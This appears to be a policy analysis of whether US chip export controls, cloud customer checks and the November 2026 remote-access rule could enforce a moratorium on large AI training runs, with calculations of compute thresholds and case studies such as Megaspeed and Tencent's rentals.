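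The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a busy criminal market in stolen cloud accounts, often ones their owners have stopped using. ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, raises a related objection in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), where "IaaS", or infrastructure as a service, means rented raw computing. ITIF doubts that identity checks would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who worked through valid accounts and went unnoticed for a long time. It also fears that the paperwork would take staff away from finding attacks.

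This is a strong objection to the rule as a defence against hackers, who need a few cheap servers for a short time, but a weak one for large training runs. The owner of a stolen account would see a bill for millions of dollars, and the provider would ask why an account inactive for a year suddenly needed 512 H100s. Stolen accounts are therefore a poor way to break a moratorium, unless the thief works inside a company that already rents on that scale.

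Providers would have to exchange information to discover that one customer is behind several accounts at different companies. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, and recommend official guidance on what the law allows. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without showing each other the rest of their lists. It works only if both companies hold matching details for a customer, so it depends on good identity checks.

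### Providers abroad

American law does not automatically bind a provider in Singapore or Dubai. The 2024 proposal placed duties on "U.S. persons", including the foreign branches of American companies, and on foreign resellers through their American suppliers. A foreign company with its own chips and data centre would have had no duties. Some companies that commented on the plans in 2021 warned that foreign customers would move to such providers.

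Egan and Heim accept that the US could not solve this alone for long. In the short term, their plan relies on American companies' large share of the cloud market. In the longer term, they want a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with extra care. The US could also threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused to join.

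The comparison with money laundering is only partly reassuring, since a great deal of laundering still goes on even though the task force has existed since 1989. A moratorium has one advantage, because a government can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a small town more easily than it can find a dishonest bank account. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which was enough for a large training run in 2023. Only a minority of them contained AI chips. The estimate is now out of date because more data centres have been built since.

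### The cost to ordinary customers

BIS estimated that checking a new account would cost $39, for about 20 minutes of a manager's time. It expected each company to open between 100 and 1,000 relevant foreign accounts a year, and put the total for the whole industry at between $78,000 and $71.5 million. The range is wide because BIS did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. The higher number included every telecommunications reseller in the country, though BIS thought the rule would not apply to most of them. But 1,000 new accounts a year is surely far too low for Amazon or Microsoft.

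Such costs can grow, as they have in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, warned in a joint letter with other associations that collecting more personal data would damage foreign customers' trust in American providers. The associations also doubted that the identity checks would do much for security, and asked Commerce to deal with AI training reports in a separate rule.

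That separation would suit a moratorium. The 2024 proposal would have required basic checks on every foreign customer, even a student using a free trial, but none on an American company renting 30,000 chips. To enforce a ban on large training runs, the government needs thorough checks on a small number of large customers, most of them domestic. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the checks would cost almost nothing compared with rentals of $200 million or more, and ordinary customers would not be checked. Even at 10^24 FLOP, a customer planning a forbidden run would be spending at least $2 million, so an afternoon of paperwork would be a small burden. The burden becomes serious only if providers also have to examine much smaller rentals in case they are parts of a larger run.

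### Stopping a domestic run for its size

No current law in the United States or the European Union appears to let the government stop a domestic customer's training run solely because of its size. The US could try the Defense Production Act, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Using it to forbid a company to train a model would be new and legally doubtful, and the company would challenge it in court. China's government could probably stop a run by administrative order, but its published rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, cover services offered to the public and exclude research that stays inside a company.

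A provider can refuse a customer without such a law, since its contracts usually let it suspend accounts that break its terms of use. But Amazon has no reason to give up a $200 million rental because of a limit that doesn't apply to its competitors. The House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would set a limit for everyone. The current US rules that restrict customers by how much computing they rent are export controls, which depend on where a company or its parent has its headquarters.

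## What export controls on chips cover

BIS applies its chip controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian goods that also have military uses. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the end use. For example, an exporter can send an H100 to a hospital in Japan without a licence, but needs one to send the same chip to China, to the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese company or, since November 2026, to a data centre in Japan that the exporter knows will give Chinese companies large-scale remote access.

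Exporters first look up the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and other components that contain them. AI servers usually also contain encryption, and encryption products have their own ECCNs. BIS added paragraphs labeled ".z" to those ECCNs so that a server classified as an encryption product still falls under the chip rules.

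BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that BIS watches for reasons of national security or missile technology. The table follows *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, with details on the five countries from National Law Review.

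| Destination of an advanced AI chip | Licence needed? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau, chips up to the level of the H200 | Yes | Case by case |
| China and Macau, faster chips; other D:5 countries | Yes | Presumes refusal |
| Other D:1 and D:4 countries, except close partners; United Arab Emirates | Yes, with some exceptions | Presumes approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the US | Case by case |
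| Most US allies | No | Not applicable |

A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country needs a licence wherever it takes delivery.

### Measuring a chip

BIS uses two measures to decide whether a chip falls under 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

TPP stands for total processing performance. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which manufacturers count as two operations, so TPP is the speed on the datasheet multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 990 × 16 = 15,840. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. If the formats give different results, the highest is the chip's TPP. BIS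 ignores the doubled speed listed on some datasheets for data with many zeros.

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calculates performance density, it counts only the area of processing dies with the three-dimensional transistors that all leading chips use. A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any one of the tests. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains their full text.

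| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Three Nvidia chips show how the tests work. The H20 is a slowed-down version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

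| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Passes under every test |
| H100 | 990 | 15,840 | 814 | 19.5 | 3A090.a |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 3A090.a |

The density tests stop manufacturers from selling small, efficient chips that customers could link together in large numbers. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 avoids the controls only if its die is larger than 625 square millimetres, so the manufacturer has to waste silicon. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need a die larger than 1,500 square millimetres, but factories cannot print a single die much larger than 850 square millimetres, which is why the H20 has a TPP just under 2,400. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a particular company by letter, as it did in April 2025 when it told Nvidia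 that the H20 needed a licence for China.

Chips that are neither made nor marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. On paper, about 1,100 gaming cards just under that limit match the computing power of the 325 H100s in the earlier estimate for a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP. The gaming cards would train less efficiently because they have less memory and much slower links, but Pluralis-8B showed that developers can train on such cards. The exemption matters little for an export policy aimed at frontier AI, but it matters considerably more for a moratorium with a low threshold.

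### Chips made outside the United States

Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims authority over some chips made and shipped entirely outside the country, such as a chip made by TSMC in Taiwan and sent to Malaysia. A foreign-made product is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Practically all advanced chips qualify, since their makers depend on American design software and machines. The exporter then checks the destination, recipient and end use as it would for a chip shipped from the US.

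The rule for advanced chips used to apply only to shipments to certain destinations. BIS extended it worldwide in January 2025, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS rescinded most of the package that made this change but kept the rule's worldwide scope. A chip also remains subject to the EAR when a foreign company builds it into its own server.

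The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), another rule from January 2025, made chip factories presume that any advanced processor they produce for another company falls under 3A090.a. A factory can rebut the presumption if BIS recognises the designer, or in some cases if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). Since November 2026 a factory has needed a licence to ship such chips anywhere for an unrecognised designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers from Israel and other countries now need individual approval. The rule would help enforce a moratorium, because a developer trying to avoid the cloud by ordering its own chips would have to persuade a factory, and in many cases BIS, that it was a legitimate customer.

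BIS can also restrict specific recipients by adding them to the Entity List. In October 2023 it added the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all. It also applied a special version of the foreign direct product rule to them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that this rule requires foreign factories to get a BIS licence before sending them chips. A listing cuts off new supplies but leaves the company with the chips it already has.

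### From October 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

The present controls began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, the supply of parts for Chinese supercomputers, and the work of Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips. BIS put the rule into force before the public comment period ended in order to prevent stockpiling, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A government planning a moratorium would face the same problem, since developers would rush to start or finish large training runs if given long notice.

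The 2022 test for chips depended partly on the speed of the links between them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, on which DeepSeek later trained DeepSeek-V3. In October 2023 BIS replaced link speed with performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because it had found Chinese buyers obtaining chips through third countries, according to two law-firm summaries from Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) and *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Technical thresholds in general can be vulnerable to this kind of workaround, since the manufacturer needed only months to design a product that met the letter of the rule and BIS took a year to change it.

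The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (December 2024) added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip, to the export controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went much further in January 2025 with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies. It divided countries into three tiers and placed a control on the weights of certain models. If it had come into use, BIS would have had a record, either a licence or a claim to an exception, of nearly every large shipment abroad. No other US measure has come as close to creating a worldwide record of who owns AI chips.

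BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In May 2026 GAO concluded that the press release announcing this decision was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, and the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect then, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, without ever having enforced it. There was also confusion about sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggests that such companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months, although Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap.

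### H200s for China

While the Diffusion Rule's status was unresolved, the government relaxed its terms for exporting chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at 15,840 and 4,800, is well within these limits. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, is just within them, and the B200 exceeds both.

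The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their chips and that shipments to China will not exceed half the number sold for use in the US. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The buyer must check its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China and several other countries. The US government takes 25 per cent of the revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The conditions exclude certain users but do not limit the size of the model that an approved buyer may train.

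A House committee found that BIS approved sales of nearly 880,000 AI chips to China in six months (CNA, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Tencent received permission to buy 150,000, and Alibaba 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it had requested. If all the approved chips were H200s, they could carry out 27 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time, each taking 90 days.

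Far fewer chips arrived. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, or about 80,000 chips if each sold for $30,000. It has since stopped shipping them, including those that BIS had already approved. Even so, the approvals show how quickly export policy can change. A moratorium that relied on chip controls would depend on every future administration keeping them strict.

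### Five more countries

The November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an elevated risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. When it reviews an application, BIS considers US national security, the strength of the country's export controls and how well its government works with BIS. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Press reports before the rule's publication also named Norway and South Africa, but they are not among the five, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

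Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt from the licence requirement, so Amazon can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one. For exempt shipments, the exporter only has to file a monthly report listing the parties, final destination, product, total processing performance (TPP), quantity and date.

The exemption makes some sense for China policy, because American companies are easier for the US government to punish. It is less helpful for a moratorium, because the companies most likely to attempt a frontier training run are American. The monthly reports would still be useful. For example, a report of 1,000 B200s would show a total TPP of 36 million. An official could divide that by 16 to get the 16-bit speed, then calculate that the shipment could complete a run of about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation.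 BIS would have this information for five countries, but not for the United States.

### Allies and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries, including the US, Japan, most of Europe and Russia, to keep common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. China and Taiwan do not belong to it. Members apply the lists through their own laws, and all members must agree to any change, so Russia can block one. BIS created 3A090 and 4A090 on its own, outside the common lists.

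Wassenaar does control powerful computers, but with an older measure called adjusted peak performance, which counts operations on 64-bit numbers. The US adopted it in the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), which dropped operations on shorter numbers because cheap consumer processors could by then perform them quickly, and counting them overstated a machine's scientific ability. The change made sense for machines that simulated nuclear explosions, but AI training uses those shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 15 times as many 16-bit operations a second as 64-bit ones, so a Wassenaar threshold is a poor guide to what it can train.

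The best-known allied controls are on chipmaking machines rather than finished chips. The Netherlands and Japan, home to ASML and Tokyo Electron, restrict sales of advanced machines to China, and BIS widened its own list in 2023, apparently to match them. ASML still expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would give American officials a period to negotiate with allies and then impose US controls directly on the allies' companies.

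The US has so far relied less on its allies to control finished chips, because the foreign direct product rule covers TSMC's output and lets Washington act alone. But the rule gives an ally no legal power of its own to stop a company from training a model on chips inside the ally's borders, and a multinational moratorium would need each government to have that power.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed investigation

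Smugglers may have brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate quoted in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If these chips are about as fast as H100s, they amount to roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That amount is modest for a policy meant to keep China behind, but very large for a ban with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, because the smuggled chips could carry out almost 1,400 90-day training runs of that size at once.

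In the best-known case, which is still under investigation, US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting some of its Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of the chips over two years. The allegations are unproven, and The Tech Portal reports that Megaspeed denies them.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. In June, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. Singapore is examining whether someone made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have been sent elsewhere, and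 Malaysia has opened its own inquiry. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies, which raises different legal questions from shipping the chips to China. Whatever the outcome, the pace of the investigation is discouraging for a moratorium, because about a year passed between its opening and the inspection, and a developer can finish a large training run in three months.

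### The agency's capacity

BIS has grown, though not as fast as its responsibilities. GAO found in June 2025 that BIS's funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions had risen from 403 to 585. More than half of the extra money came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent most of it on controls against Russia and on a new office for the security of information technology. The enforcement branch gained 76 positions, to reach 247. The branch that writes rules and handles licences gained one, to reach 218, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). BIS asked Congress for money to hire almost 200 more agents.

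By April 2026, nearly 20 per cent of BIS's staff had turned over and the agency was processing about 25 per cent fewer licences, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Two months later, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) concluded that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce its controls for China and Hong Kong. The audit examined whether BIS checked on exported goods within the required time and held violators to account.

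These findings support the Brookings commentary's doubts about the government's capacity, at least if enforcing a moratorium meant inspecting chips one by one. An agency that supervised a few dozen large data centres would need different skills but not necessarily more people.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to make diversion easier to detect. It would direct Commerce to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips, such as inspections of the buyer's site, declarations by companies, or chips that report their location by answering a signal. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a dispute about location tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new,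 untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, recalls that Nvidia representatives told him in private that the company could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing.

At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI clouds outside the US to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. This makes it hard to argue that chips can't be tracked. But the software is weaker evidence of a chip's location than a mechanism built into the chip would be, because a suspected smuggler controls the machine it runs on.

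By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The measures were not yet law, but Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so they will probably become law.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones, which would give owners time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, although Commerce could choose a stricter method. The bill also applies only to exports, so the mechanism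 would have to be extended to chips in the US before a moratorium could rely on it.

### Where the controls stop

The EAR do not restrict what an American company does with its chips in the United States. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, authorises it to regulate exports, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. OpenAI could install another 100,000 B200s in Texas and begin a training run of 10^27 FLOP without BIS's permission. BIS could not restrict such a run by lowering the TPP limits or adding countries to a list, so Congress would have to pass a different law.

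Export controls also largely do not cover chips that are already abroad in permitted hands. A British laboratory that bought H100s without needing a licence may train any model on them, and a licence requirement introduced later applies to the next shipment or transfer, not to the chips it already has. The main exception is the new rule on remote access for Chinese companies, which can apply when a data centre changes the use of its existing chips. BIS can attach conditions to a new licence, and could in principle limit the number of FLOP the buyer may use. But most allied buyers do not need a licence, so the condition would not apply to them.

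US law may also cover Chinese-made chips, but it is hard to enforce inside China. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's advanced Ascend chips could break American rules, since the factories that made them had probably relied on controlled US technology. The warning may deter a cloud provider in Europe or the Gulf that also wants to buy from Nvidia, but a Chinese laboratory using Huawei chips in China has no American supplier to lose and faces no American inspections. Controls on chipmaking machines can limit how many such chips China produces, but only the Chinese government could stop a training run on chips already in the country.

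## When renting counts as exporting

A Shanghai company that rents chips in Jakarta sends code and data there over the internet and receives a trained model, while the chips stay in Indonesia. For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS treated this as a service that needed no export licence. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre outside the United States has needed a licence to rent more than a certain amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Anyone who knowingly supplies the data centre with chips for that purpose has also needed one.

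### Why a rented chip was not an export

The EAR apply to commodities such as chips, to software, and to technology, which here means technical know-how. BIS explains how the rules apply to particular kinds of business in letters called advisory opinions. In January 2009 it concluded that selling computing capacity over a network was outside the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). In a 2011 opinion, BIS applied similar reasoning to the foreign employees who maintain a provider's systems.

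BIS reaffirmed its position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), and took the same approach to software. A foreign customer's use of a program on an American server was not an export if the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Customers could still be exporters if they sent controlled designs to a server abroad, though BIS exempts some data that stays encrypted.

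The opinions made sense when the main worry was that a foreign buyer might copy a machine or learn how to build one. Running a simulation on a distant computer allows neither. But the chip controls of 2022 were meant to deny China the computation itself, and a developer with an H100 for three months can train the same model whether it rents or owns the chip.

BIS began to respond in October 2023, when it required a licence for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS did not expressly state in the rule whether a chip was "for" a company that only rented it. In May 2025 BIS issued a policy on rented computing, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Suppliers were to treat it as a warning sign if a cloud provider would use their chips to train AI models for Chinese companies, because the models might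 be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List.

The guidance of 31 May 2026 on Chinese-owned companies outside China also did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026). Sellers could still service the machines.

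### What Chinese companies rented

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips in the mid-2020s. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to new data centres that served Chinese customers. It says that smugglers probably took some of the chips to China as well, but that there was little reason to smuggle chips a company could apparently rent lawfully.

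Tan discusses the two cases in which the size of the rental is known. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, has access to 15,000 B200s in Japan through a $1.2 billion contract. The evidence on other companies is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* mentions allegations that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, prefer to train their language models in South-East Asia, but gives no number of chips. It also reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI laboratory, was apparently trying to rent in Europe.

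Wiley's account of the law implies that such rentals were lawful at the time, since US export controls did not stop data centres abroad from offering remote access to Chinese customers. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney say more cautiously, in *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), that the earlier rules "arguably" did not prevent such access. BIS now claims that some of these arrangements broke a rule in force since 2023.

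The INF Tech and Tencent rentals are poor examples of anonymous access to the cloud. Each involved thousands of scarce chips, and a provider that commits so much capacity to one customer normally negotiates a contract and knows who is paying. But journalists and officials are most likely to discover large deals, and they might never have noticed a Chinese company that rented 300 chips under another name.

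### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act. The bill defines remote access roughly as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. BIS could then regulate such use whether or not anything had crossed a border, including a Chinese company's use of chips in Virginia.

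The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that a narrower text is pending in the Senate, which had not approved the bill by 27 November. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January, the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Nvidia has warned its customers that the bill would give the government broader authority over cloud services and could expose providers and their customers to legal action. BIS had campaigned for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the extra authority. In November, BIS issued a rule on remote access without waiting for the Senate.

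### The rule of November 2026

The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before BIS had considered public comments. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and may then revise the rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

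The new section 744.24 of the EAR is an end-use control, so whether a supplier needs a licence depends on how the chips will be used. It needs one if it knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, will go to a data centre abroad that provides more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP to certain companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney count 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

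The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close ally such as Japan, and its operator can be an American company. For example, Amazon can equip a site in Malaysia under the exemption from the five-country rule, but would need a licence if it knew the site would rent more than the permitted amount to Alibaba.

Linked data centres, in the sense described earlier, count as one, even if the link is purely digital. This prevents an operator from dividing 3,000 chips among six nearby buildings and treating each separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

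BIS reviews applications case by case and allows none of the usual licence exceptions. It can also send a particular company a letter requiring a licence for specified chips and destinations, as it did with Nvidia's H20.

#### How much computing twelve million TPP is

The figures below, from National Law Review, are the smallest numbers of each product that exceed the trigger. BIS had not expressed the trigger in terms of hardware.

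| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to pass the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The trigger is low compared with earlier US policy. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the trigger. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look carefully at data centres above 10 megawatts. The 95 servers that hold 758 H100s draw only about 1 megawatt.

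To compare the trigger with a moratorium's compute threshold, it has to be converted from speed into total FLOP. For H100s at the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, the calculation is:

number of H100s = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

useful speed = 758 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP a second

work in one year = 3.0 × 10^17 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

At this speed, a customer who stays just under the trigger passes 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. The next table compares the trigger with the two known rentals, assuming that INF Tech's chips are as fast as B200s and that each company uses all its chips for one run.

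| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the trigger | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the trigger | 12 million | 1 | 39 days | 13 months | More than 10 years |
| INF Tech | 83 million | 7 | 6 days | 8 weeks | 18 months |
| Tencent | 540 million | 45 | 21 hours | 9 days | 12 weeks |

Both rentals are far above the trigger, so their providers now need a licence to continue. If BIS refuses, the rule will have stopped two rentals large enough to break a moratorium, Tencent's at any threshold up to 10^26 FLOP and INF Tech's at any threshold up to 10^25. But a Chinese customer can still complete about nine training runs of 10^24 FLOP a year on chips that need no licence. That limit is reasonable if the American government wants to stay ahead of China, but it would leave a serious gap in a ban that begins at 10^24 FLOP.

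The trigger also does not depend on how long the chips are rented. A data centre that gave a Chinese company access to 800 H100s for four hours would exceed it, although the company could perform fewer than 5 × 10^21 operations in that time. A data centre that rented out 700 H100s for five years could stay below it.

The rule's text refers to computing provided to "companies" in the plural, so BIS appears to count all the Chinese customers at one data centre together. Ten customers with 100 H100s each would then pass the trigger, even if none of them trained anything large. But one developer could stay below the trigger at each site by renting 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers with no other Chinese customers. The 3,500 chips could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 12 weeks, before any loss from splitting the work. BIS could argue that the developer had linked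 the sites by training on all of them together, but each provider would see only its own rental.

#### What sellers have to find out

A company that sells servers to a data centre cannot protect itself by not asking questions, because "knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS expects the seller to find out how the data centre checks its customers, and to be able to hand over that information. The checks must cover whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. BIS says this is to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

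If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives the data centre a strong reason to check its customers, since it may otherwise be unable to buy chips. BIS's 2024 proposal would have required cloud providers themselves to check their customers, but only American providers and their foreign resellers. The new rule covers foreign providers with no American owner through their suppliers.

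Holland & Knight notes that the customer checks seem to go further than the licence requirement. The requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, while the checks also cover who controls the customer. If a Chinese minority shareholder makes the important decisions at a company in Singapore, the checks could cover that company even though the licence requirement does not.

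BIS says in the introduction to the rule that a licence is also needed if a customer from another country is training AI models for a Chinese company, helping to train them, or providing models to one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also describes the requirement as covering models supplied to companies in D:5 countries. The restriction on training closes an obvious gap, since a Chinese developer could otherwise hire a foreign contractor to rent the chips. The restriction on providing models could be very broad. Read literally, it might cover a French AI company that rents a large cluster in Norway and sells access to its finished model to a bank in Shanghai.

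#### Chips already in the data centre

A data centre operator may buy chips to serve European customers and later rent them to a Chinese company. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence. Whoever has the chips at the time must get the licence, even if they played no part in importing the chips. According to National Law Review, sellers who ship chips without a licence must tell buyers about this requirement and tell them to follow BIS's guidance on checking customers.

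The duty still applies when the chips are built into a foreign-made server. The EAR normally exempts foreign products that contain only a small proportion of American content, but a company that knows of the forbidden use cannot rely on that exemption.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the trigger when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one after that date "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that expects to replace its chips every few years, but a weaker one to a company that has finished buying and plans to use the same chips until they wear out.

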